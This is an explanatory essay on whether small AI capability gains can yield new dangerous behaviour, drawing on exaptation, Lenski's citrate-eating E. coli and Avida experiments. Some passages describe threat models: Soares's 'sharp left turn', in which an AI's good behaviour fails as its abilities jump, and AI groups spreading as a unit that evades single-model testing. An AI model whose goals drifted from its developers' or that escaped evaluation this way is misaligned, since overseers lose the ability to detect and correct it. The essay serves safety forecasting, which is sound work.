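# Can incremental capability gains produce qualitatively new dangerous behavior, as evolutionary innovations do?

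## What counts as new, and how far evolution is a guide

Evolution works by small steps. Offspring differ slightly from their parents, and the differences that help them survive and breed become more common and add up over many generations. But a few of those steps made new ways of life possible, such as flight or life on dry land. AI systems also tend to improve a little at a time. An *incremental gain* is a small improvement over the previous model or organism, in line with the past rate of improvement. Researchers disagree about whether incremental gains in AI can produce a dangerous ability of a new kind, and about whether anyone could predict one.

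Feathers are the standard biological example. The earliest ones, according to Live Science's *Exaptation*, belonged to dinosaurs that could not fly, so feathers must first have had another use, perhaps keeping the animals warm. Someone measuring how well each generation's feathers held heat would have seen insulation improve slowly but learned nothing about flight.

Computer security gives a parallel in AI. Developers train language models to write and repair ordinary code because customers want that. But a model that can find and fix a mistake in a program already has much of what it needs to use that mistake to break in. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model from the AI company Anthropic, showed a jump in the ability to find and exploit such mistakes.

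### Words for new things

A *key innovation* is a new trait that lets a lineage (a line of descent) use resources or live in ways it couldn't before. Biologists have traditionally credited key innovations, new environments and mass extinctions with setting off bursts of diversification. However, *How to Investigate the Origins of Novelty* cites experiments in which the outcome depended heavily on the genetic variation a population already had. *Approaches to Macroevolution* suggests that the size of a change in an animal's body may be only loosely related to the size of the change in what the animal can do.

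Some new uses need hardly any new parts. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, proposed keeping the word "adaptation" for a trait that natural selection built for its present use, and using *exaptation* for a trait that arose for another use, or for none, and later took on its present one. One of their examples, taken from Darwin, is the unfused skull of a young mammal, which helps the head through the birth canal. Young birds and reptiles also have unfused skulls, though they only have to get out of an egg, so the trait existed before it had this use.

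Gould and Vrba's account of feathers, which they presented as a common scenario without vouching for it, includes several such changes of use. Feathers evolve for warmth. Larger feathers on the arms then help a running animal catch insects, and the enlarged arm makes flight possible. Much later, the African black heron, which still flies, also uses its wings to shade shallow water so that it can see fish. Gould and Vrba thought that a transformation on this scale probably could not have come from steady improvement at a single task. They also said that finding a small, running, feathered dinosaur ancestral to birds would settle the first step. The flightless feathered dinosaurs now known come close to that.

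*Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* argues that a penguin's wing is simply an older structure that selection modified for swimming, and that a change of function needs no new term. That may be right about biological vocabulary, but what matters for forecasting, whatever it is called, is that the trait could be observed before its new use could.

A new trait can also exist for a long time before it has much ecological effect. *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* (Erwin, 2017) distinguishes *novelty*, the origin of a feature that ancestors lacked, from *innovation*, which happens when the novelty has enough impact that removing the organism would noticeably change its ecological network. Grasses split into their major groups at least 25 million years before grasslands became widespread. Fossil silica grains from their leaves show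 that they were present but ecologically insignificant throughout that time. Similarly, an AI model can acquire an ability long before anyone does damage with it.

Erwin's other term, *potentiation*, refers to earlier changes that make a new trait reachable without yet producing it. In Nautilus' *Where Does Novelty Come From?* (2026), he gives the example of distal enhancers, stretches of DNA that switch on a gene from far away, which lets an animal use the same gene in many places. He says all animals have them, but sponges and jellyfish don't use them, while insects and vertebrates use them constantly. When the interviewer asked whether anyone can identify a potentiating change before the novelty it enables has appeared, Erwin said no. If the same is true of AI, much safety testing will struggle to serve its purpose, which is to find dangerous behavior before it appears.

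*Another Story of O*, from 2026, reports that evolutionary novelty still has no widely accepted definition. *Phenotypic Novelty in EvoDevo* describes an ongoing dispute over whether every qualitative change is an accumulation of small changes or whether some arise by a different mechanism. Biology therefore has no settled theory of sudden change that AI researchers could apply.

The last term, *major transition*, is the most demanding. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out the idea in 1995. In the sense used here, it is an evolutionary change in which units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as one. The clearest case is the complex cell, which most likely began as a union of a bacterium and a host cell that could each live and reproduce alone. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* requires a change in what selection acts on, with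 the parts losing their capacity to reproduce independently, so working together is not enough. Human society does not meet this standard, although it was eighth on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's original list. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* gives that entry as an example of why critics found the list lacking in unity.

Other authors apply the phrase to any change that alters what can evolve next. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) uses it for changes in how nervous systems are wired. In a nematode worm, signals run mostly one way, from sensing to movement. In an insect's brain they also loop back, so a signal can persist for a while. This allows new kinds of working memory and lets the animal learn about events separated in time. Selection for efficiency or robustness, rather than for memory, could have favoured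 this kind of rewiring. In the vocabulary above, this is potentiation, because no separate units merged.

### What training does and what a scaling law predicts

A language model is a program with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. Training starts from random parameters. For each token in a passage, the training program computes the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token based on the text before it. The loss is 0 if *p* is 1, and about 4.6 if *p* is 1 in 100. The program then uses calculus to find the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. It moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then train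 the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks they can score, such as writing code that has to pass a test.

Nobody writes grammar or programming into the model. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell note in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that many people were surprised that predicting the next token led to such abilities at all.

The average loss falls in a regular way as models grow. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's average prediction error to its size, data and computing power. A common form is

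L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to smaller models. *E* is the error that would remain for any model, because text is partly unpredictable. If *a* is about one third, a model ten times larger has a second term a little less than half the size. Computing power comes in because the cost of training grows with both *N* and *D*. Developers rely on such regularities. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, quotes OpenAI's report on its model GPT-4, whose developers predicted some aspects of its performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power.

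"Some aspects" is an important limit. The loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a million comes from code that breaks into software, and that a larger model's loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 1, roughly from ignorance to competence. The overall average moves by four millionths, and nobody looking at the curve would notice. A forecast of average error can therefore be excellent and still leave open which particular abilities a model will have. (Whether some abilities really appear abruptly as models grow, or only seem to because of how researchers score them, is a separate dispute.)

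How dangerous a system is also depends on both its capability and its propensity. *Capability* is what a system can do when someone directs it to, and *propensity* is what it tends to do without being asked. A locksmith can open every door on the street but may have no propensity to do so. Either can increase while the other stays the same, and they need different tests. An evaluator measures capability by pushing the model as hard as possible towards the task, and propensity by giving it some other task and watching what it does.

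### Three ways danger could arrive

A dangerous ability could grow smoothly. On this view, it is an ordinary ability at a higher level, so anyone who measures it in each new model can use the trend to predict roughly when it will reach a level that matters. Surprises would then come from careless measurement.

A new behavior could come from *recombination*, which here means any joining of existing parts or skills into a new function. (Geneticists use the word more narrowly, for the reshuffling of DNA.) Each part may have improved smoothly and visibly while the function was absent, because a part was missing or nothing had yet brought the parts together. Feathers fit this description. Extrapolating from the function's past performance gives no warning, since there is nothing to measure until the function appears. An evaluator would have to test the parts and guess what they might produce together.

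The remaining possibility is a new kind of unit, as in a major evolutionary transition. The danger would then come from a group of AI systems that persisted and spread as a whole, and testing any one member might not reveal it.

A single case can involve more than one of these. A group might form by small steps, and a smooth gain in one skill might finally let two others combine.

### The human case

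The best-known argument from evolution to AI concerns humans. Within a few million years of splitting from the chimpanzee line, humans became vastly more capable, though nothing suggests that their brains changed at a similar rate. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects something similar from AI and calls it the "sharp left turn". He points out that humans reached the Moon even though natural selection never favoured rocket engineering. Humans also sharply raised the records for life on Earth on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo. He expects that some AI system will likewise begin to work well far outside the situations it was trained on.

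His second claim, about propensity, is that training pushes a system towards competence because many different tasks teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately. He sees no comparable force pulling its goals towards the ones its developers intended. Natural selection gave humans appetites that led them to leave descendants, but once humans understood enough, they invented condoms and could satisfy those appetites without having children. He claims an AI's good behaviour would fail in the same way, just as its abilities took off. He states this position more than he argues for it.

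Airspeed is an odd thing to measure, though. People 100,000 years ago had much the same anatomy and probably much the same intelligence as people now, but they could not fly. Much of what caused the sharp rise in human airspeed therefore happened after the brain had evolved.

Pope attributes the jump in human abilities to culture. When an animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost. He supposes, conservatively, that a brain makes two small updates a second over a generation of 20 years, which comes to about 1.2 billion updates for each step of genetic evolution. If humans pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture still accumulates information roughly 100,000 times faster than genes do. In his account, human abilities jumped when people found a way to pass on more of what they learned, and brains didn't need to improve suddenly.

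Pope argues that AI training has no such waste to remove. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and keeping only a slight change to the starting design. He allows that AI could still improve rapidly if AI systems speed up AI research or actively gather training data for abilities they lack. Neither route depends on the analogy with evolution, and he expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump.

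This is a strong reply to the argument from the human case. It is a weaker reason to ignore evolution altogether, as Pope recommends, because it deals with only one mechanism, and others, such as exaptation, don't require a lifetime of learning to be lost.

The account of culture also has a gap. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, from January 2025, Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but says that Pope has counted only the transmission of ideas. Science also needs people to reject bad ideas and keep building on the rest. Byrnes thought that the AI models then available did not do this significantly, and that a system that did could go far beyond what humans know. He thought the transition would probably be more gradual than a single training run. His description of the models is now out of date. He noted that AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical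 conjecture on its own, and AI systems have since settled several.

Paul Christiano gave a different reply to the human case in 2018, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) quotes. He argued that chimpanzees were not under selection for technology, science or building up culture. It is therefore unsurprising if fairly simple changes would have made them much better at all three, and if progress looked abrupt once selection began to favour these abilities. AI developers, by contrast, aim at usefulness the whole time, so usefulness should rise without a jump. A commenter on the post draws a comparison with a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it fast, so that a graph would show a jump in algebra skill but not in physics skill.

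Ngo doubts that developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their systems. He put the probability at 30 per cent, a figure he called very rough. Whole fields have overlooked good ideas for years. Developers also cannot specify exactly which abilities they want, so they train on what they can measure and hope that the skill carries over.

He also raises the possibility that the landscape itself is steep. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, a chain of learners lasts on average 1/(1 − *p*) steps. That is 10 steps at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 and 100 at 99. A small gain in copying accuracy can therefore greatly increase how much culture survives, whatever selection favours. Another commenter replied that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the total number of skills a group can keep might still rise smoothly.

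Christiano's argument, usually cited as a case for gradual progress, suggests that dangerous abilities could change abruptly. He expects smooth progress in whatever developers optimise but the opposite in everything else, writing that features of human technology which nobody is optimising "change rapidly all the time". Developers who want a useful coding assistant are not optimising its skill at breaking into software, so his case for gradual progress in usefulness gives no assurance that by-products like this skill will also develop gradually.

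### Where training resembles selection

The comparison is difficult partly because it is unclear which part of AI development corresponds to evolution. Byrnes likens the genome to the code that researchers write and a lifetime of learning to the training run, so evolution corresponds to the researchers' search for better designs. The table uses the more common pairing of natural selection with training.

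| | Natural selection | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of improvement | Random variation, followed by unequal survival and breeding | A gradient that gives a direction for every parameter |
| Goal | None; what pays changes with the environment | A score that developers choose and can change |
| Foresight | None | None in the gradient, some in the developers |
| Lineages | Millions of species | A few large families of models |
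| What passes on | Genes, plus culture in some species | The whole trained model, copied exactly |

The table leaves out the similarity that matters most for the cases, which is that evolution and training both reward a result, whatever mechanism produces it. A mutation that helps an animal keep warm spreads, and a parameter change that lowers the loss stays in the model, regardless of what else either makes possible later. Both processes therefore accumulate structure that nobody specified, which is enough for exaptation to begin.

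Gradients make training far quicker than evolution by natural selection. An animal's death gives very little information about which of its genes were at fault, while a gradient assigns a share of the error to each of billions of parameters. But a gradient gives only the best small change for the present score. Like selection, it contains no information about what that change might combine with a thousand steps later.

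AI training differs from evolution in that developers can, at least in principle, look ahead. They can stop a training run, test the model, and change the goal if they dislike what they find. This helps only with abilities that someone has thought to test for.

The small number of AI lineages makes forecasting harder. Trees, wings and eyes evolved many times, so biologists can study how often a result recurs. The largest AI models come from a handful of companies that borrow one another's methods, so an ability that appears in all of these models may reflect one shared training method. Developers, unlike paleontologists, can repeat the same process with a different *random seed*, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, but this is very expensive for the largest models.

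Trained models can be copied, which removes the delay that grasses went through. A useful mutation starts in one organism and needs many generations to spread. Every copy of a model has everything the model learned, so all users receive its new abilities on the day of release, including any that the developer has not found.

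## Bacteria that learned to feed on citrate

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from almost identical cells, and they have been evolving in separate flasks ever since. After about 31,000 generations, one population began to feed on citrate, which had been in every flask from the first day but which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. None of the other 11 had done so after 70,000 generations, according to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli in a novel citrate-only resource environment* (Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues, 2020). Researchers can rarely watch a key innovation arise. In this case they could also study cells from before it arose, because Lenski's laboratory had frozen living samples of every population every 500 generations.

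Each day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid that contains a little glucose. The cells multiply until the glucose runs out, then sit idle until the next day. Each population grows back 100-fold, which takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100). The cells do not exchange genes, so new genetic variation in each population comes only from its own mutations.

The liquid holds about 12 times as much citrate as glucose, and a molecule of either has six carbon atoms, so most of the potential food was out of reach. Nobody chose that amount of citrate to provide food. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*, traces the recipe to Bernard Davis, who around 1950 was using penicillin to isolate mutant bacteria and found that citrate helped the penicillin kill. Citrate also keeps iron dissolved, but far less citrate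 is needed for that. Later laboratories copied the recipe without changing the amount.

*E. coli* can digest citrate that is inside the cell, and it has a gene, *citT*, for a transporter protein that brings citrate in. But it uses that gene only when there is no oxygen, and Lenski's flasks are shaken in air.

### Three stages

Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, divided the evolution of citrate use into three stages. In *potentiation*, earlier mutations made it possible for the trait to evolve. In *actualization*, a mutation first produced the trait, and in *refinement*, later improvement made it useful.

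Actualization came from a copying error in one cell. A cell switches a gene on at a promoter, a stretch of DNA in front of the gene. The promoter in front of *citT* does not work in air, but that of a neighbouring gene, *rnk*, does. The error duplicated a segment of 2,933 DNA letters that included *citT*, so that the two copies lay end to end. This put one copy of *citT* behind the *rnk* promoter, and the cell began making the transporter in air. Both the transporter and the promoter already existed, so this was recombination in the broad sense used here, and an exaptation.

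To check this account, Blount and colleagues connected each promoter to genes that make bacteria glow. In air, the normal *citT* promoter produced no light above background, and the *rnk* promoter produced plenty. The new arrangement produced weak, brief spikes of light in two strains from late in the experiment. The team also collected 13 bacteria that had descended from a citrate-feeding cell but could no longer feed on citrate, and all 13 had lost the duplication.

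The new ability barely worked at first. When the team put one copy of the new arrangement into a closely related strain that could not use citrate, the cells took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate, and then grew erratically. In the experiment they would have had less than a day to start. Even so, the altered strain had a 1 per cent advantage over its parent.

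Part of the trouble was that the transporter, CitT, brings in a citrate molecule, with six carbon atoms, by pushing out a smaller one such as succinate, with four. Refinement made this exchange beneficial to the cell. The number of copies of the new arrangement rose, to nine in one cell line, and a strain that the team gave many copies grew strongly on citrate. In *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation in the Lenski evolution experiment*, Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015) identify a different mutation as the most important. It switched on a second transporter, DctA, which brings the lost succinate back in.

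The earlier, potentiating changes had nothing to do with citrate in the flask. *E. coli* growing on glucose releases acetate, then feeds on the acetate once the glucose is gone. Quandt and colleagues studied a mutation in *gltA*, the gene for an enzyme that handles acetate inside the cell. They restored the original gene in two strains from generation 25,000 that carried the mutation. With extra acetate in the liquid, the mutation gave both strains an advantage over the versions with the original gene. It also helped keep the first weak citrate feeders from dying out.

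Once the bacteria could feed strongly on citrate, however, the same *gltA* mutation became harmful. Competing branches of the population then acquired several new *gltA* mutations, and those the team tested reduced the enzyme's activity below its original level. It would therefore have been hard to tell from the final bacteria alone that the earlier mutation had helped citrate feeding survive.

### Two cloudy flasks

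Blount's account of the discovery suggests that the change looked sudden to observers. On 25 January 2003 a member of the laboratory, Tim Cooper, noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the rest. Tests found no definite contaminant, but contamination had caused every earlier case, so the laboratory ended the population. In March it restarted the population from the sample frozen at generation 33,000, and in April the flask turned cloudy again. This time the researchers tested whether the cells could live on citrate. None of the colonies from 8 April could, but 70 to 97 per cent of those in samples from the following days could.

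Yet cells with a weak form of the ability had been in the flask since at least generation 31,500. At 6.6 generations a day, that is more than seven months before the population expanded. The mutation was a single step, but its first effect was tiny, and the change became visible only after the ability was refined. Erwin's distinction between a novelty and an innovation with ecological effects applies here over months instead of millions of years.

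The effects were large once they came, with the number of cells at the end of each day rising about fourfold. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (Turner, Blount and colleagues, 2023) reports that the citrate feeders released succinate and two similar substances, and that a surviving lineage without the new ability evolved to feed on them. This raised the number of limiting foods in the flask from one to at least five.

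### Replaying the experiment

Stephen Jay Gould, co-author of the paper on exaptation, also suggested that if we rewound the tape of life, any replay would take a path "radically different from the road actually taken", as *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* quotes him. *Contingency* is the dependence of an outcome on its particular history. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* distinguishes this meaning from another common one, that an event is merely unlikely. An event can depend on an earlier one and still be quite probable once the earlier one has happened.

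Lenski's freezer made it possible to test which kind this was. If citrate feeding needed only one very rare mutation, then cells from any date should have had the same small chance of producing it. If it depended on earlier mutations, cells from later dates should have done better. Blount, Borland and Lenski, who published the results in 2008, revived cells from many points in the population's history, let them evolve again and looked for citrate feeders. (The nearest equivalent in AI is to repeat a training run with a different random seed.)

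The experiments used 270 clones, each a strain grown from a single cell. Citrate feeders arose 17 times, from 13 of the clones, all of which dated from generation 20,000 or later. Blount also reports no citrate feeders among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations.

In 2012, Blount and colleagues placed most of these clones on the population's family tree, which had split into three long-lived branches by generation 20,000. In the branch that later gave rise to citrate feeding, 8 of 37 tested clones evolved the trait again, compared with 2 of 55 and 2 of 97 in the other two. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least two potentiating mutations had occurred, one before the branches separated and another only in the successful branch.

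The team also investigated how the earlier mutations had helped. These mutations might have made the DNA rearrangement more likely, or more useful once it occurred. The team gave many copies of the new arrangement to the ancestor and to one clone from each branch. All four could then grow on citrate, but the clone from the successful branch grew much faster and more consistently. The earlier mutations therefore affected how well the rearrangement worked, though the team could not rule out some effect on how often it happened.

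A clone's evolutionary history changed its odds of producing a citrate feeder, but even in the best branch, most clones never did. When the trait did return, the mutations behind it varied. Blount and colleagues examined 19 citrate feeders from the replays, and all had mutations affecting *citT*. Eight had duplications like the original, no two with the same boundaries. Six had a mobile piece of DNA inserted nearby, which brought its own promoter. Monitoring *citT* activity in air would have had a good chance of catching all 19, while a search for the exact original mutation would have missed them.

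### Why the first step had to wait

The replays did not show what the ancestor had lacked. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) measured this directly in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential*. They built a piece of DNA with *citT* behind the *rnk* promoter and inserted it into the ancestor and clones from before the innovation. Each altered strain then competed with an otherwise identical strain that had an empty insert.

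Unexpectedly, switching on *citT* became harmful after seeming slightly useful on the first day of the experiment. It gave the ancestor an advantage of about 1 per cent, close to the smallest difference such a test can detect. In 11 of 23 later clones the altered strain lost, and in five of those it lost by more than 20 per cent. The table follows the line of descent that led to the citrate feeders.

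| Generation | Effect of switching on *citT* (95% interval) | Prospects for a new citrate feeder |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and early clones | +1.7% (0.0 to 3.3) | Loses to better mutations for using glucose |
| About 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% (−7.2 to −3.6) | Loses even to its own parent strain |
| 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% (−1.3 to 2.0) | Loses to rivals |
| From 29,000 | +2.4% (1.4 to 3.4) | Among the best mutations still available |

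A helpful mutation like the one in the top row can fail to spread because these bacteria cannot combine useful mutations from different cells, so each lineage has to outgrow the others. A lineage with a 2.4 per cent advantage doubles 6.8 times a day, compared with 6.64 for ordinary cells, and gains about 28-fold on them over 30 days. A lineage with a 10 per cent advantage would gain about a million-fold in the same time and would soon crowd out the first.

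Early in the experiment, the bacteria could still make many large improvements in how they used glucose. As the populations made these improvements, progress slowed, and by generation 29,000 a gain of 2.4 per cent was enough for a lineage to last until the *dctA* mutation arrived. Leon and colleagues therefore argue that the innovation required the lineage to return to a state in which the first step was beneficial, and the competition to ease.

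That may also explain why the other 11 populations have not evolved to grow on citrate. A mutation in a gene called *nadR* occurred at about the time when switching on *citT* became harmful, and all 12 populations have mutations in *nadR*. Nobody has shown that the *nadR* mutation caused the harm. If it did, ordinary adaptation to glucose made growth on citrate harder to evolve in every population, and only one has overcome that obstacle.

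### The objection from direct selection

Other biologists think Lenski's group attributed to the bacteria something that was due to the design of the experiment. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, started from a 1982 paper in which Barry Hall reported accidentally obtaining citrate-feeding bacteria in about two weeks. They gave *E. coli* either citrate alone or citrate with a trace of other food. In the second case, they left the cells for a week between transfers instead of a day, so a cell that could use citrate even weakly had days to benefit from it.

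The researchers obtained 46 independent citrate feeders. The first appeared after 12 generations, and strong forms followed within 100. The four genomes they sequenced had extra copies of *citT* and, in the stronger strains, a new promoter in front of it, much as in Lenski's flask. Strains with *citT* deleted never gained the ability.

The result most relevant to Lenski's experiment came from his own ancestral strain, which produced citrate feeders within nine weeks in 6 of 12 flasks with citrate at his concentration. These cells had gone through none of the 20,000 generations of preparation that had seemed necessary in the replays. Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the trait was rare in Lenski's experiment because the daily transfers diluted weak citrate feeders away before they could improve.

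Lenski's strain was also handicapped by a broken copy of *dcuS*, a gene that *E. coli* needs to switch on the DctA transporter. Another common laboratory strain, K-12, has a working copy, and 15 of 16 K-12 flasks produced citrate feeders under the same conditions. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) think all 12 of Lenski's populations would probably have gained the trait quickly if he had begun with K-12.

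Minnich and Hovde also estimate that the trait appeared about when chance alone would have produced it. They put the chance of a cell switching on *citT* in air at about 1 in 10⁵, and the chance of a mutation that makes up for the broken *dcuS* at 1 in 10⁹ or 10¹⁰. Multiplying these gives about 1 in 10¹⁴, and by their count roughly 10¹⁴ cells had lived in the experiment by generation 33,000.

That calculation is the weakest part of the case. It assumes that both mutations occurred together in one cell, but in Lenski's flask the *citT* mutation came first and gave a small advantage, and the other could occur later in that cell's descendants. A constant rate also doesn't explain why only later clones produced citrate feeders in the replays.

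The selection experiments are much harder to dismiss. Leon and colleagues, whose group has long worked with Lenski's, reply that starvation hides the effect of genetic background, which is the point in dispute. If cells without the mutation cannot grow, switching on *citT* is beneficial in any genetic background, however much it slows growth on glucose. Starvation also removes the competing mutations that would otherwise crowd out weak citrate feeders. Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, adds that billions of mutations had occurred in each of his populations, so a shortage of mutations cannot be why the trait was so difficult to evolve.

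Some details of the 2016 results fit this reply. Lenski's strain evolved the trait in six flasks. Five of these contained glycerol as the trace food, and only one contained glucose, which his populations live on. In all six, the bacteria evolved only the weak form of the trait.

Minnich and Hovde answer that strong and weak selection led to the same genetic solution, which they consider the most important finding of all. They are right that the solution was the same, and this is a good reason to think it was predictable, but it doesn't show that history was irrelevant. The direct-selection experiments rule out the idea that the ancestor was many mutations away from any use of citrate, but they don't show what happens in flasks refreshed daily, where 11 of 12 populations have failed to gain the trait over decades. The first step was available throughout, and whether it survived depended on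 the lineage's history and on what the environment favored.

Van Hofwegen and colleagues also object to calling the citrate feeders a new species, since no gene with a new function had evolved. They may be right, but the lack of such a gene makes the case more relevant to forecasting, because the population gained a new food supply without one.

### What could have given warning

The usual measure of progress in Lenski's experiment is fitness, or how fast a population grows in competition with its ancestor. Fitness rises smoothly, and Lenski reports that a formula with two adjustable constants, fitted to early data, accurately predicts it far into the future. After 50,000 generations, a typical population was about 70 per cent fitter than the ancestor, and typical pairs of populations differed by only a few per cent. Like a scaling law, the formula predicts overall improvement well but doesn't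 predict particular abilities, such as feeding on citrate.

Knowledge of the cell's components would have helped more. Hall had suspected in 1982 that his mutants had switched on a normally inactive transporter. In 1998, five years before the flask turned cloudy, Pos and colleagues identified the transporter CitT and showed that K-12 could grow on citrate in air if it made enough CitT. Lenski's group knew that citrate feeding might evolve but, Blount writes, made no special effort to test for it.

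A well-informed observer could therefore have said what was likely to happen and which gene would be involved, but it would have been far harder to say when or in which flask. Quandt and colleagues could not detect the *gltA* mutation in their sample from generation 30,000. This means the branch about to take over made up less than about 5 per cent of the population, so a survey of the most common cells would have missed it.

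A test like that of Van Hofwegen and colleagues, run in 1988, could have shown within weeks that the ancestor could readily evolve to use citrate. But anyone who used that result to forecast when this would happen under the experiment's daily routine would have been about 15 years too early. Evaluators of AI models face a similar gap between what a model does in ordinary use and what it can do when someone deliberately tries to elicit a capability.

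### How often innovations recur

It is hard to generalise from one trait in one species, and other laboratory innovations have been easier to repeat. Lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli*, normally enters through one protein on the cell's surface, but in 24 of 96 populations it evolved to use a second one. *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* describes a replay with bacteria that had already evolved resistance to the virus, in which none of 12 populations produced the innovation. At the usual rate of one in four, the chance of that result would have been about 3 per cent, so the researchers concluded that starting with resistant bacteria had made the innovation less likely. An innovation can therefore recur often and still depend on history, in this case the history of another organism.

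The fossil record has examples of innovations that appeared after a long delay and then evolved repeatedly. Blount describes work by Dick and colleagues on bryozoans, which are small colonial sea animals. Two bryozoan innovations, a hard shield over the soft front of the body and a water-filled sac beneath it, could evolve only after certain spines had. They appeared 22 million and 33 million years after the spines, and then evolved several times independently. Dick and colleagues concluded that such traits are close to inevitable given enough time, and that history mainly affects when they appear.

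In a broader count in 2006, Geerat Vermeij listed 55 innovations that had evolved more than once and 23 that had supposedly evolved only once. The apparently unique ones were significantly older. This could mean that early evolution was less repeatable or, as Vermeij pointed out, that other lineages with the same innovations died out and left no trace. If they did, the true share of repeatable innovations is higher than in his list. In Lenski's flasks, for example, weak citrate feeders may have arisen many times and vanished before anyone looked.

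Another weakness of lists like this is that biologists compile them in hindsight. Daniel Rabosky argued in 2017 against identifying key innovations by the bursts of new species that seem to follow them. Such a burst can have other causes, and a trait can open up a new way of life without producing a burst. Anyone who starts with a successful group and looks for the trait behind its success will usually find a candidate, and will overlook the groups that had the same trait and did not flourish.

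## Complex functions built from parts that first served other uses

Computer experiments avoid the problem of hindsight, because researchers can run the same process many times and count the runs in which no complex function evolved. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports such an experiment with self-copying programs that could evolve a difficult logical operation. *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems* (Barve and Wagner, 2013) calculates how many foods a cell's metabolism can use when it has only been required to use one.

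### Programs that evolved to compare two strings

Avida is software in which small programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for running time. Each of these digital organisms is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. A population had room for 3,600 organisms, and each new organism replaced a neighbour or its own parent.

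An organism received extra running time if it read strings of 32 binary digits and output the correct result of a logical operation. Avida rewarded nine operations. The simplest doubled an organism's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU gives a 1 wherever its two inputs match and a 0 wherever they differ. An answer was rewarded only if all 32 digits were correct.

Only one of the 26 instructions performs logic. This instruction, *nand*, gives a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. Computing EQU takes at least five *nand*s. One method computes A *nand* B, uses *nand* to combine that result with A and separately with B, and then combines the two answers the same way. This produces XOR, which marks the places where the inputs differ. Applying *nand* to two copies of XOR flips every digit and gives EQU. Another five-*nand* method produces OR as an intermediate result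 instead of XOR. Avida rewarded both XOR and OR separately from EQU.

| Operations that earned a reward | Populations | Reached EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the bottom row tried an average of 21.5 million different programs, more than the 12.2 million in the top row. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of the ancestor's length, and selection did not favor programs that had only some of the parts of EQU.

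For the middle row, Lenski and colleagues removed the rewards for one or two of the eight simpler operations, testing every combination, and at least one population evolved the complex function EQU in each case. The drop from 46 to 34 per cent is small enough to be due to chance. Removing one or two rewards therefore did little to prevent EQU from evolving, but no population evolved it when all eight were removed.

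In one population, the team took the first program that performed EQU and disabled its 60 instructions one at a time. Disabling any one of 35 of them stopped the program from performing EQU, and 22 of those 35 were also needed for simpler operations. The program gained EQU through a single mutation, but 26 of the 27 newly evolved instructions that EQU relied on had already accumulated over the previous 110 steps.

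Other populations took between 51 and 721 steps to reach EQU, counting each birth that changed the genome as a step. In principle, 16 mutations would have been enough. The last parent before EQU could perform from four to all eight of the simpler operations, and each of the eight was missing from at least one such parent, so no single operation would have been a reliable warning sign.

### Steps backward

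In the population that the team analyzed in detail, the mutation just before EQU broke a simpler operation and cut fitness by about half. Only two organisms ever had that genome. The next mutation produced EQU, and EQU disappeared when the team reversed the harmful mutation. In 3 of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. Anyone tracking performance along those lines of descent would have seen it fall just before its largest gain.

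Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, found this less surprising than it looks. A harmful mutation that arises at rate μ₁ and lowers fitness by a fraction *s* lasts about 1/*s* generations, during which the mutation that rescues it arises at rate μ₂. Such pairs therefore form at a rate of about μ₁μ₂/*s*, compared with μ₁ for a single useful mutation. An instruction in Avida mutates about once in 400 copies, so if the first mutation halves fitness, pairs form about 1/200 as often as single useful mutations. Mutation rates at any one site are much lower in most real organisms, and they thought such pairs would be unlikely to spread by selection there.

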